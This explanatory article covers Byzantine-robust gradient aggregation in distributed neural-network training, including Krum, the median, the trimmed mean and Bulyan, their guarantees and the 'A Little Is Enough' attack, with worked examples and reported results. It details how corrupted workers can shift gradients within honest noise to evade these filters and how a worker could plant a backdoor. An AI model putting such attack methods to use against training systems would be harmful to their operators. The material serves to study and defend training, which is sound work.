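# Attacks that evade Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation in distributed training

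## Why can one faulty worker ruin distributed training?

Byzantine-robust gradient aggregation methods are used to train a neural network on many machines when some of them may send wrong results, because of a fault or because an attacker controls them. The methods replace only the plain average that combines the machines' results at every step. Since 2019, researchers have published attacks that get past these methods with errors small enough to look like ordinary statistical scatter.

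### One training step

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training data. The gradient of the loss contains a slope for each parameter, which is how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly against its slope, computes a new gradient, and repeats.

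Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much computation, so each step estimates it from a random sample, called a mini-batch. For recent language models, these samples are still very large. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), gives a typical batch size of 4 to 60 million tokens, or word fragments.

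Data-parallel training divides that batch among many workers. A worker is a machine, or a group of machines, that holds a full copy of the model and computes one gradient per step from its own share of the data. In the chip clusters that How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* describes, the chips average their gradients among themselves. Most research on corrupted workers assumes a central machine instead, the parameter server, and *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) still treats that arrangement as the standard one. With n workers, a step runs as follows:

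1. The server sends the current parameters x to all n workers.
2. Worker i draws a mini-batch and computes its gradient, Vᵢ.
3. Every worker sends its gradient back.
4. The server combines them with an aggregation rule F and updates the parameters: new x = x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ).

The learning rate γ sets the length of the move. In ordinary training, F is the average. In some papers, workers send back updated parameters instead of gradients. If each worker takes one local step from the same starting point, averaging the parameters gives the same result as averaging the gradients.

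### Honest noise

Even workers that are functioning correctly compute different gradients, because they see different data. Suppose a model has a single parameter w and its loss on an example y is ½(w − y)², so the gradient on that example is w − y. If the examples have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, and w is 5, then the true gradient, averaged over all the data, is 2. The gradient on a single example could easily be anything from −6 to 10.

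Averaging over a batch of b independent examples divides the gradient's standard deviation by the square root of b. A batch of 100 reduces it from 4 to 0.4, and a batch of 10,000 reduces it to 0.04. Four honest workers with 100 examples each might send gradients of 1.8, 2.1, 2.4 and 1.9. The spread of honest gradients around the true one is called honest noise. The four gradients average 2.05, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves from 5 to 4.795, towards the best value of 3.

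How To Scale Your Model notes that gradients become almost noise-free as the batch grows, which holds for the average over the whole batch. Each of n workers sees only 1/n of the data, so its gradient is √n times noisier than the average, or ten times noisier in a run with 100 workers. Any defence that compares workers with one another has to tolerate this higher noise.

Noise also accumulates across parameters. If each of d parameters has noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared distance between one worker's gradient and the true gradient is dσ². With 100 million parameters and a σ of 0.001, the typical distance is 10, although hardly any single entry is off by more than 0.003. An honest gradient can therefore be far from the true one, possibly by more than the true gradient's own length, without any single entry looking unusual.

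### Generals and workers

The word "Byzantine" comes from a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Several generals surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. Some are traitors, who can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". The paper proves that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The same three had already published the underlying problem without the story in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport later explained that a problem attracts more attention when it comes with a story.

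Only part of this applies to distributed training. The two-thirds condition arises because a traitor can send different messages to different people, whereas a worker in the server arrangement sends one vector, only to the server. The description of the traitors, who "may do anything they wish", does carry over. So does the second requirement, that a small number of traitors must not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues thought a bad plan was hard to define and did not try, but in training it is easier to define as an update far from the one the honest workers' gradients support.

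*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) set out the threat model that most later work has kept. Up to f of the n workers may send any vector. They know the aggregation rule, see every honest gradient before choosing what to send, and can coordinate. Honest workers draw their samples independently from the same data, so each of their gradients is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. The server is assumed to be reliable; where that is in doubt, standard techniques can replicate it across several machines. If a worker sends nothing, the server records a vector of zeros.

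Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, work in much the same setting and prove that no aggregation rule can be robust unless fewer than half the workers are corrupted (n > 2f). If half are corrupted, they can behave exactly like an honest group with a different gradient, so the server cannot tell which half is honest.

A faulty worker isn't necessarily malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the conference version of the 2017 work by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of faults, alongside attackers. An attacker doesn't need to own any machines if it controls the link between a worker and the server, as Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg point out in *A Little Is Enough* (2019).

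The assumption that the attacker is omniscient, meaning that its corrupted workers see everything, is deliberately generous to the attacker. A defence that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against every weaker one, but an attack demonstrated only with full knowledge may be impossible for a real attacker. The advantage of full knowledge varies. Baruch and colleagues observe that when all workers sample the same data, an attacker with enough workers can estimate the mean and spread of the honest gradients from the gradients its own workers would have sent if uncorrupted.

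### Why the average fails

One corrupted worker is enough to take complete control of an average. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule that multiplies each gradient by a fixed non-zero weight λᵢ and adds up the results:

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

The plain average is the case where every weight is 1/n. Let U be any vector the attacker would like the server to use, and let worker n be the corrupted one. It sends

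Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Put this into the rule and the honest terms cancel, leaving exactly U. That is the whole proof.

In the example above, suppose an attacker controls the fourth worker, while the first three still send 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4, which add up to 6.3. The attacker wants the server to use −2, the reverse of the true gradient. The four values must then add up to −8, so the corrupted worker sends −8 − 6.3 = −14.3. The average is now −2, and the parameter moves from 5 to 5.2, away from the best value.

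If the attacker reverses the true gradient in this way at every step, the distance from the best value grows by 10% per step, from 2 to about 235 after 50 steps. Without the attacker, and ignoring noise in the honest workers' gradients, the distance would have fallen to about 0.01 over the same 50 steps.

Giving the suspect worker less weight does not help. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the corrupted worker has to send −38.9 instead of −14.3, and the server still ends up with −2. Only a weight of zero would stop the attack, and the server would have to know which worker is corrupted to set it. The attacker also doesn't need to see the honest values. If it guessed that each honest worker would send 2, it would send −14, and the unweighted average would be −1.925, close to the −2 it could reach exactly if it saw those values.

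Ordinary hardware faults are usually much milder than this. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated a single defective GPU among 16 in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models, GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They took the error patterns from simulations of the chip's circuits. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76% of the runs finished with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) within 1% of the fault-free value. This is partly because averaging divides a finite error in one worker's gradient by n.

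Some runs did much worse, though. In one 16-bit format, with the defect active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the 95th percentile was 192.4. Across formats, 17% to 42% of the runs on the smaller model crashed. Dividing by n doesn't help when a fault turns a gradient entry into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), because the average then also becomes infinite or NaN.

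Dividing by n doesn't protect against an attacker, because the corrupted worker can multiply its error by n before sending it, as the proof does by dividing by λₙ. But the multiplied error is easier to detect. A value of −14.3 stands out among 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4, and with 1,000 workers the same reversal would take a value of about −4,000. A server can catch such values by examining the gradients before combining them, and rules such as Krum, the median and the trimmed mean do so in different ways.

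### What an attacker might want

The example has the attacker driving training backwards, the crudest of three aims that call for different attacks and leave different traces.

Most of the early literature studied attacks that aim to stop training or ruin the model. Baruch and colleagues call this aim "not very interesting" because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the operator notices. In the training loop they describe, the server tests the model after every round and returns the best version it has seen, so an attack that begins late wastes computing time but doesn't destroy the earlier model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as availability violations and also finds that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal them.

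An attacker could also leave the model slightly worse than it would have been. The operator would have no clean run to compare it with, because nobody trains a large model twice to check. Hardware faults show that this outcome is possible. In some of the runs that Tyagi and colleagues examined, the loss curve looked the same as the fault-free one while the parameters drifted steadily away from those of the fault-free run, and the finished models did worse on two language-understanding tests. The researchers could tell because they had a fault-free run for comparison. Even so, repeated fault-free runs differed by up to 1% in perplexity, so the researchers could not confidently attribute smaller damage to a fault.

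The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. The faults mostly disturbed the gradients only slightly, yet the models could end up with different final parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) likewise found that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage, and that the error causing the largest immediate jump is not necessarily the most harmful.

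The third aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only on inputs the attacker picked. For example, a face recogniser might mistake one particular person for another, or an image classifier might give a fixed answer whenever a small square appears in the corner. The earliest version, from 2017, added altered images to the training data, and NIST records many subtler ones since. A corrupted worker can plant a backdoor without touching the shared data, by computing its gradient on examples the attacker made. The server never sees those examples, so defences that search the training set for poisoned examples can't find them.

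This attacker wants the model to do well on everything else, so the model will pass the tests that would expose a wrecked run. NIST notes that in federated learning, where phones or institutions train a shared model on their private data, most backdoors planted this way fade if the compromised participants take part only occasionally. A corrupted worker in a data-parallel run, however, takes part in every step.

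## How do Krum, the median and the trimmed mean filter gradients, and what do they guarantee?

The median and the trimmed mean compare the workers' gradients one coordinate (the entry for a single parameter) at a time, while Krum compares whole gradients. Both approaches depend on the honest majority sending similar values.

The one-parameter model with a true gradient of 2 illustrates how each rule works. Suppose six honest workers send 1.5, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, which average 2.0, and a seventh, corrupted worker sends −26, so n = 7 and f = 1. The plain average of all seven is −2.

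### The median and the trimmed mean

Statisticians used the median and the trimmed mean long before anyone applied them to gradients. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how well both rules perform in distributed training.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for a coordinate and takes the middle one. In the example the sorted values are −26, 1.5, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, so the median is 1.9. To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server discards a fixed share β of the values at each end, where β is at least f/n, and averages the rest. Here it drops one value from each end, −26 and 2.4, and the remaining five average 1.92. The server repeats either rule for every coordinate, so the result may be a vector that no worker sent.

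The attacker gains nothing by sending an extreme value. If the corrupted worker had sent 1.5, the same value as one honest worker, the median would still be 1.9 and the trimmed mean 1.92. The rules limit the damage but don't remove it, and the attacker can do that damage without sending an outlier.

Yin and colleagues measured how far the trained parameters end up from the best ones when each of n workers holds b examples. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the error with the trimmed mean is

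(f/n) · 1/√b + 1/√(nb)

The first term is the attacker's contribution, which is one worker's noise multiplied by the fraction of workers that are corrupted. The second is the ordinary noise of an average over all nb examples. In the one-parameter model, a single example has a standard deviation of 4. With 100 examples per worker and 5 of 25 workers corrupted, both terms are 0.08.

The median's error bound has a third term, 1/b, because the median of skewed honest noise differs from its mean even without an attack. This term stops mattering once each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers. In exchange, the median's guarantee requires only a limit on how skewed the noise is, while the trimmed mean's requires extreme values to be exponentially rare. The median also works without an estimate of f. For the trimmed mean, the server has to choose β, and too large a value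 loosens the guarantee.

In 2018, Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier and 40 workers. Two of the workers trained on false labels, with 0 changed to 9, 1 to 8 and so on. Accuracy with plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, but it was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The two workers did not try to evade the rules, so the test is only weak evidence of how the rules would perform against an attacker who did.

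### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum picks one worker's gradient and uses it unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues rejected a simpler rule, picking the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, because it fails against two corrupted workers. For example, suppose two corrupted workers join the six honest ones above. The first sends 1,000, and the second sends 144.6, the average of all eight values. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks 144.6.

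Krum prevents this by leaving distant gradients out of the score:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of gradients.
2. For each worker, it finds the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to that worker's own.
3. It adds up those squared distances to get the worker's score.
4. It uses the gradient with the lowest score.

In the seven-worker example, each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. The closest values to 2.1 are 1.9, 2.3, 1.8 and 2.4, so its score is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.26. The other honest values score between 0.37 and 1.25, and −26 scores about 3,097. The server uses 2.1 because it has the lowest score.

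Krum can still select a corrupted gradient, but only if it is close to honest ones. At most f − 1 of its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours can belong to the attacker. The rest are honest, and the corrupted gradient must be close enough to them to score lower than every honest gradient.

With Krum, the server loses the noise reduction that comes from averaging, so MultiKrum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 4 it averages 2.1, 1.9, 1.8 and 2.3, which gives 2.025. With m = n − f = 6 it averages all the honest gradients, which gives 2.0.

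### A large error in one coordinate

Krum's distances add up differences over every coordinate, so in a large model they can hide a large difference in a single coordinate. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) points out that two points that differ by only 1 in each of d coordinates are √d apart. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) bases an attack on this weakness.

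Suppose each of the d coordinates of an honest gradient has noise with standard deviation σ. Two honest gradients each carry their own noise, so the expected squared distance between them is 2dσ². The attacker takes the average of the honest gradients, which has little noise, and adds an error Δ to one coordinate. The squared distance from this vector to an honest gradient is about dσ² + Δ². As long as Δ is smaller than σ√d, the corrupted gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another, so it gets the lowest score and Krum selects it.

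With 100 million parameters and a σ of 0.001, Δ can be almost 10, which is about ten thousand times the normal variation among honest values for that coordinate. A median of that coordinate alone would have excluded such a value.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Bulyan to close this gap. The server runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen gradient each time, until it has selected θ = n − 2f gradients. Then, in each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the θ − 2f values closest to it. Later papers use slightly different counts, such as n − 2f − 2 and n − 4f − 2 in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). Damaskinos and colleagues start from the m gradients that MultiKrum keeps and average the m − 2f values nearest their median. In the seven-worker example, the four kept values have a median of 2.0, and the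 two closest to it, 1.9 and 2.1, have a mean of 2.0.

Krum's convergence proof doesn't rule out a poor model, because a neural network's loss function has many flat regions and an attacker with this much room can steer training towards a bad one. Damaskinos and colleagues call such a guarantee weak resilience. Strong resilience also requires every coordinate of the output to be within a distance of order 1/√d of the same coordinate in some honest gradient, which is roughly the noise in one coordinate when the total noise is held fixed. In the example, this requirement cuts the possible error from about 10 to the order of 0.001.

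In 2018, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found it highly effective against existing aggregation rules. Bulyan withstood it but needed larger batches. The following year, Baruch and colleagues evaded Bulyan too by adding a small error to every coordinate.

### How many corrupted workers, and at what cost?

The table shows each rule's output in the seven-worker example, the most corrupted workers it allows out of 25, and how the amount of computation grows with n and d.

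| Rule | Output for the seven gradients | Workers required | Most corrupted workers out of 25 | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.00 | no corrupted workers | 0 | nd |
| Median | 1.90 | 2f + 1 | 12 | nd |
| Trimmed mean | 1.92 | 2f + 1 | 12 | nd log n |
| Krum | 2.10 | 2f + 3 | 11 | n²d |
| MultiKrum, m = 4 | 2.025 | 2f + 3 | 11 | n²d |
| Bulyan | 2.00 | 4f + 3 | 5 | n²d |

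The differences between the robust outputs mean little, because a different set of six honest gradients could change their order. How many corrupted workers each rule tolerates matters more, and Bulyan's extra protection halves the number the server can withstand.

The n² in the last three rows comes from comparing every pair of workers. With 25 workers there are 300 pairs, and each comparison runs over all d coordinates. In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues measured the total slowdown in TensorFlow when no attack was under way, and found 19% with MultiKrum and 43% with Bulyan.

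### What did the original proof of Krum guarantee?

Blanchard and colleagues defined a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, in which α is an angle of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees. Write g for the true gradient, ‖g‖ for its length, F for the rule's output, and E for an average over the random draw of data. A rule has the property if two conditions hold whatever the f corrupted workers send:

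1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a fixed combination of the corresponding averages for honest gradients.

The left side of the first condition is an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way, so the condition means that the average update points in a direction that lowers the loss. The second condition keeps the update from occasionally being very large.

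Krum satisfies both conditions if n is greater than 2f + 2 and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

Here √d · σ is the typical size of one worker's noise. As the left side approaches ‖g‖, α approaches 90 degrees and the guarantee weakens.

For 25 workers with 5 corrupted, the factor η is 11.3, so one worker's noise must be less than about an eleventh of the gradient's length. If the noise is as large as the gradient, each worker needs a batch more than 127 times bigger to meet the condition, because noise falls only with the square root of the batch size. The condition becomes harder to meet as workers are added in the same proportions. For 250 workers with 50 corrupted, η is 85, and with the same noise the batch has to grow about 7,300-fold.

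The seven-worker example narrowly meets the theorem's condition. With n = 7 and f = 1, η is 4.24. A batch of 100 gives noise of 0.4, so η times the noise is 1.70, which is less than the true gradient of 2. The theorem then guarantees only that the average output is at least 0.30. With a learning rate of 0.1 and accurate updates, the gradient shrinks to 1.8 after one step and 1.62 after two, when the condition no longer holds.

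The same thing happens in any successful run, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a good solution, while the noise may not. Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum reaches a region where the gradient's norm is at most η√dσ. They warn that corrupted workers can exploit the noise inside that region to bias the server's choice.

### The robustness coefficient

Whether η could be smaller was an open question in 2017. Later work made progress by measuring a rule's error against the honest average, with no assumption about how the gradients arose. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if its squared error is never more than κ times the squared honest noise. Any sufficiently large κ meets that definition, so one rule can have many valid values. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues defined the smallest, the robustness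 coefficient κ*:

κ* = the largest possible value of ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² / V_S

In this formula, S is any group of n − f workers, x̄_S is the average of their gradients, and V_S is the average squared distance of those gradients from x̄_S. The maximum runs over all possible gradients and all groups S, because the server cannot identify the honest group. For the plain average, κ* is infinite.

A rule can lose accuracy without any outlier, as in this example from a proof by Bareilles and colleagues. Of 25 workers, 20 are honest. Twelve honest workers send 1 and eight send 0, so the honest average is 0.6 and V_S is 0.24. The five corrupted workers also send 0, making 13 zeros and 12 ones. Each worker's Krum score covers its 18 nearest neighbours. A worker that sent 0 has 12 neighbours that agree with it and 6 at distance 1, so it scores 6. A worker that sent 1 scores 7. Krum picks the lower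 score and outputs 0, and the ratio of its squared error to V_S is 0.36 / 0.24 = 1.5. So κ* for Krum is at least 1.5 when n = 25 and f = 5.

The median is also 0 here, so its coefficient is at least 1.5 too. The trimmed mean is 0.47, much closer to 0.6, and the plain average is closest at 0.48. A robust rule can therefore do worse than no defence when the attacker is this restrained.

The proof of the upper bound for Krum and MultiKrum has two steps. First, the server keeps the gradients with the lowest scores. Divide each score by the number of gradients it covers, and the average for the selected gradients can't exceed the average for the honest ones, which is at most 2V_S. Second, any gradient's n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself, must include at least n − 2f honest workers. A gradient that is close to its neighbours is therefore also close to a good part of the honest group. Combining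 the two gives

κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f) / (n − 2f)

When m is large enough, a second argument gives MultiKrum a lower ceiling, because each corrupted gradient that gets through counts for only 1/m of the output. With 25 workers and 5 corrupted, this ceiling drops below Krum's once the server averages at least 13 gradients. The bounds for n = 25 and f = 5 are:

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
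|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.50 | 7.77 |
| MultiKrum, m = 20 | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Median | 1.50 | 7.11 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |

The upper bounds for the median and the trimmed mean come from Allouah and colleagues, and 0.33 is the minimum for any rule. For Krum, the 2026 work lowered the upper bound only from 8 to 7.77 and raised the lower bound from 1 to 1.5. Its larger contribution is the bound on MultiKrum, which practitioners had long preferred to Krum because it performed better in experiments. Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. That is correct for robustness in the sense of κ*, but Damaskinos and colleagues had already proved MultiKrum's weak resilience in 2019.

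The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which rule is best. The trimmed mean has the lowest upper bound, but the exact coefficients for it and the median are unknown, and Bareilles and colleagues list both as open problems.

These bounds also resolve the 2017 question about η, which falls from 11.3 to 2.8 and no longer grows with the number of workers if the corrupted share stays the same. A κ* of at most 7.77 means that Krum's output is never further from the honest average than √7.77, or 2.8, times the honest noise. Because the honest average is correct on average, the first resilience condition holds whenever 2.8 · √d · σ is less than ‖g‖. The newer analyses count one more neighbour in each score than the original rule did. A run whose noise equals its gradient would need batches about 8 times larger, instead of 127 times.

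### What the guarantees assume

Yin and colleagues and Blanchard and colleagues both assume that honest workers sample independently from the same data. An operator can meet this assumption by shuffling the data and assigning it to workers at random, but this isn't possible in federated learning, where the data belong to the participants. There, an honest worker with unusual data looks like an attacker.

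The definition of κ* doesn't need this assumption, but the guarantee is weaker without it, because differences in data increase the spread of honest gradients that κ* multiplies. Allouah and colleagues studied workers that each compute exact gradients on a different dataset. If the average squared difference between those gradients and their mean is at most G², the squared length of the gradient where training ends up can be as large as 4κG², however long training continues. With the ceilings on κ in the table, that is about 31G² for Krum and 11G² for the trimmed mean.

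Experiments from 2023 tested five attacks with MNIST divided very unevenly among 17 workers, 4 of them corrupted. Accuracy without corrupted workers was 98%. Under the worst attack for each rule, it fell to 27% with the trimmed mean, 19% with the median and 10% with Krum, which is no better than guessing. Replacing each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before applying the rule raised the worst-case accuracies to between 70% and 79%.

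Shuffling the data doesn't ensure that the other assumption holds, that noise is small relative to the gradient. An error in the aggregate can cancel the honest average if it is equally long, or reverse it if it is longer. With 25 workers and 5 corrupted, the ceilings in the table rule out a reversal only if the honest noise is below 61% of the honest average's length for the trimmed mean, 47% for MultiKrum, 37% for the median and 36% for Krum. The proofs can't show that a real training run stays below these levels, so the noise has to be measured.

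Model size makes this harder. The number of parameters d doesn't appear in the bounds on κ*, but the noise that κ* multiplies grows with d. With 100 million parameters and a σ of 0.001, the honest noise is 10, and a κ* of 2.67 would allow an error of 16. Spread evenly over all coordinates, that error changes each of them by only 0.0016, less than twice the normal noise. The rules themselves are partly responsible. If the noise is only known to have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can be of order σ√(εd), where ε is the corrupted share, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The best possible is σ√ε, which is 10,000 times smaller at 100 million parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) also describes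 the two rules' dependence on d as suboptimal, and recommends them for being simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but neural networks are high-dimensional.

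## How can a change smaller than normal gradient noise do damage?

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean can't discard an attacker's values that sit among the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues based an attack on this in *A Little Is Enough*. Every corrupted worker sends the same vector, the honest average with a small shift in every coordinate.

### Noise cancels out, but a steady shift doesn't

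A small change can do damage because an attacker can push in the same direction at every step, unlike random noise, whose direction varies. Researchers studying attacks and defences had previously assumed that an attacker needs to make large changes. Baruch and colleagues attribute this assumption partly to the finding that a little random noise helps gradient descent.

If one coordinate of the gradient has standard deviation σ across 51 honest workers, averaging their gradients leaves noise of σ/√51, or about 0.14σ. Over 100 steps this noise adds up to about 1.4σ, because the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. A constant shift of 0.36σ adds up to 36σ over those 100 steps.

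The true gradient counteracts this drift. In the one-parameter model, where the best value is 3 and σ is 0.4, a shift of 0.36σ adds 0.144 to every gradient. Training settles at w = 2.856, where the true gradient is −0.144 and cancels the shift. The loss there is only 0.01 above its minimum, which would hardly matter to an operator.

The same push does more damage if the loss is flatter. Suppose the loss curves 100 times less, so that it is 0.005(w − y)² on an example y instead of ½(w − y)². The true gradient now balances the push only when w is 14.4 away from its best value, where the loss is 1.04 above its minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, the drift takes a few thousand steps. A neural network's loss is nearly flat in many directions, and the attack pushes on every parameter at once.

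### How large a shift can the attacker use?

The attacker needs to know where the honest values are to stay among them. It can estimate their mean μ and standard deviation σ from the gradients its own workers would have sent if they were honest, because all workers sample the same data. With 12 corrupted workers, the estimate of μ is typically off by σ/√12, or 0.29σ, and the estimate of σ is off by about a fifth. The error in μ is nearly as big as the shift in the example above, but it changes direction from step to step, so it cancels out like other noise.

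In each coordinate, all the corrupted workers then send

μ + zσ

where z sets the size of the shift. A shift in the other direction, μ − zσ, works equally well.

Baruch and colleagues chose z by asking how far out the corrupted value can be and still be the median. Their example has 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out than its own. Those two and the 24 corrupted workers then make up the top 26 of the 50 values, and the median is the corrupted value. In general, the number of honest workers needed is

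s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. The next step assumes that each coordinate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across workers. The paper infers this from the workers' drawing their data independently from the same source. That doesn't follow, although averaging over a batch of examples does bring most distributions closer to a normal one. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. The original formula takes the z at which

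Φ(z) = (n − s) / n

For the example this is 48/50 = 0.96, so z is 1.75.

The formula has a flaw, because it divides by all 50 workers when only the 26 honest ones are scattered. Beyond 1.75σ one would expect to find 26 × 0.04, or about one honest worker, and the attacker needs two. Counting only honest workers gives

Φ(z) = (n − f − s) / (n − f)

which is 24/26 = 0.923, and z falls to 1.43. One of the reviewers who assessed Baruch and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2019 conference wrote the fraction this way while tidying up the notation. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, give the same corrected formula when they describe the published attack. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), which repeated the attack with 24 of 50 workers corrupted and saw a similar outcome, puts the allowed shift at about 1.5, which is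 also closer to 1.43 than to 1.75.

Baruch and colleagues write that enough honest workers will lie further out than the corrupted value "with high probability", which is too strong for either formula. If the noise is normal, at least two of the 26 honest workers lie beyond 1.75σ in only 28% of coordinates, and beyond 1.43σ in 60%. The attack still shifts the median in the other coordinates. If no honest worker lies beyond the corrupted value, the 24 corrupted values are the highest, and the median is the average of the two highest honest values, which are also far above the mean.

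The permitted shift depends heavily on how many workers are corrupted. The table compares the example with the paper's main experiments. It treats the 20% corruption in the CIFAR-10 experiment as 10 of 51 workers.

| Setting | n | f | s | z, original formula | z, corrected formula | z used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | none |
| MNIST experiment | 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
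| CIFAR-10 experiment | 51 | 10 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.0 |

If one of 51 workers is corrupted, the attacker would need 25 of the 50 honest workers to have values further out than its own, so the corrected formula gives z = 0.

In both experiments the shift was at least twice what either formula allows. Baruch and colleagues say they kept the shift at or below 1.5 to leave a margin under 1.75 for estimation errors, but 1.75 applies only when nearly half the workers are corrupted. The values their corrupted workers sent were not the median, so the formula can't be the reason the attack worked.

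Later researchers have mostly treated z as a parameter to tune. *FedSECA* (2024), a study of federated learning between organisations, found the computed value ineffective there and chose a z of about 1 by trial. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) tested several attacks on image and language models, including one with a z of only 0.1, which it calls mild.

### The effect on accuracy

The 2019 experiments used two small image classifiers. The MNIST network had one hidden layer and almost 80,000 parameters, and it classified 96.1% of the test digits correctly without an attack. The other network had about a million parameters and reached 59.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

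Baruch and colleagues first measured how much harm a given shift does when it reaches the model in full. They shifted the values of all 51 workers and used plain averaging with no defence. The table shows the best accuracy each network reached.

| Shift applied to all workers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

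Accuracy falls much more on CIFAR-10, which Baruch and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task. The workers' gradients soon converge on the right direction on MNIST but vary more on CIFAR-10, so σ is larger there and the same multiple of it is a larger change. These accuracies are the best reached at any point in training, so an operator who tests every version of the model and keeps the best one still ends up with lower accuracy.

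They then corrupted only some of the workers and compared the aggregation rules. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers corrupted and a shift of 1σ, accuracy dropped by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging.

These must be relative drops, since a network that starts at 59.6% can't lose 66 percentage points. The paper's backdoor results fit this reading, because it describes a fall from 59.6% to 54.2%, or 5.4 percentage points, as a 9% degradation. So accuracy fell to about 20% with Krum, 29% with Bulyan, 33% with the trimmed mean and 43% with plain averaging. Random guessing would score 10%.

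On MNIST, the attacker controlled 12 of the 51 workers and used a shift of 1.5σ. The methods ranked in the same order as on CIFAR-10, with Krum worst and plain averaging best, but they lost less accuracy. In both experiments, Krum's final accuracy was close to the table's figure for a shift applied to every worker, about 20% against 20.9% on CIFAR-10 and about 80% against 77.8% on MNIST. This would happen if Krum picked the corrupted vector at most steps.

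Corrupting only 5% of workers cut Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 33%. With 10% corrupted, all three robust rules lost a lot of accuracy.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) independently obtained similar results the next year in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*. They trained the same MNIST network with 51 workers, 12 or 24 of them corrupted, and repeated each run five times. With a shift of 1.5σ, Krum's best accuracy was again about 80%. On CIFAR-10 it was about 20%, even though they used a different network and a version of Krum that averages many low-scoring gradients instead of picking one.

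In their conference abstract, Baruch and colleagues add CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and claim that accuracy falls by 50% on all three datasets with fewer than a quarter of the workers colluding. This is hard to reconcile with the first version of the paper, in which even shifting every worker by 1.5σ reduced the MNIST network's accuracy by only 19%.

### Why did plain averaging do best?

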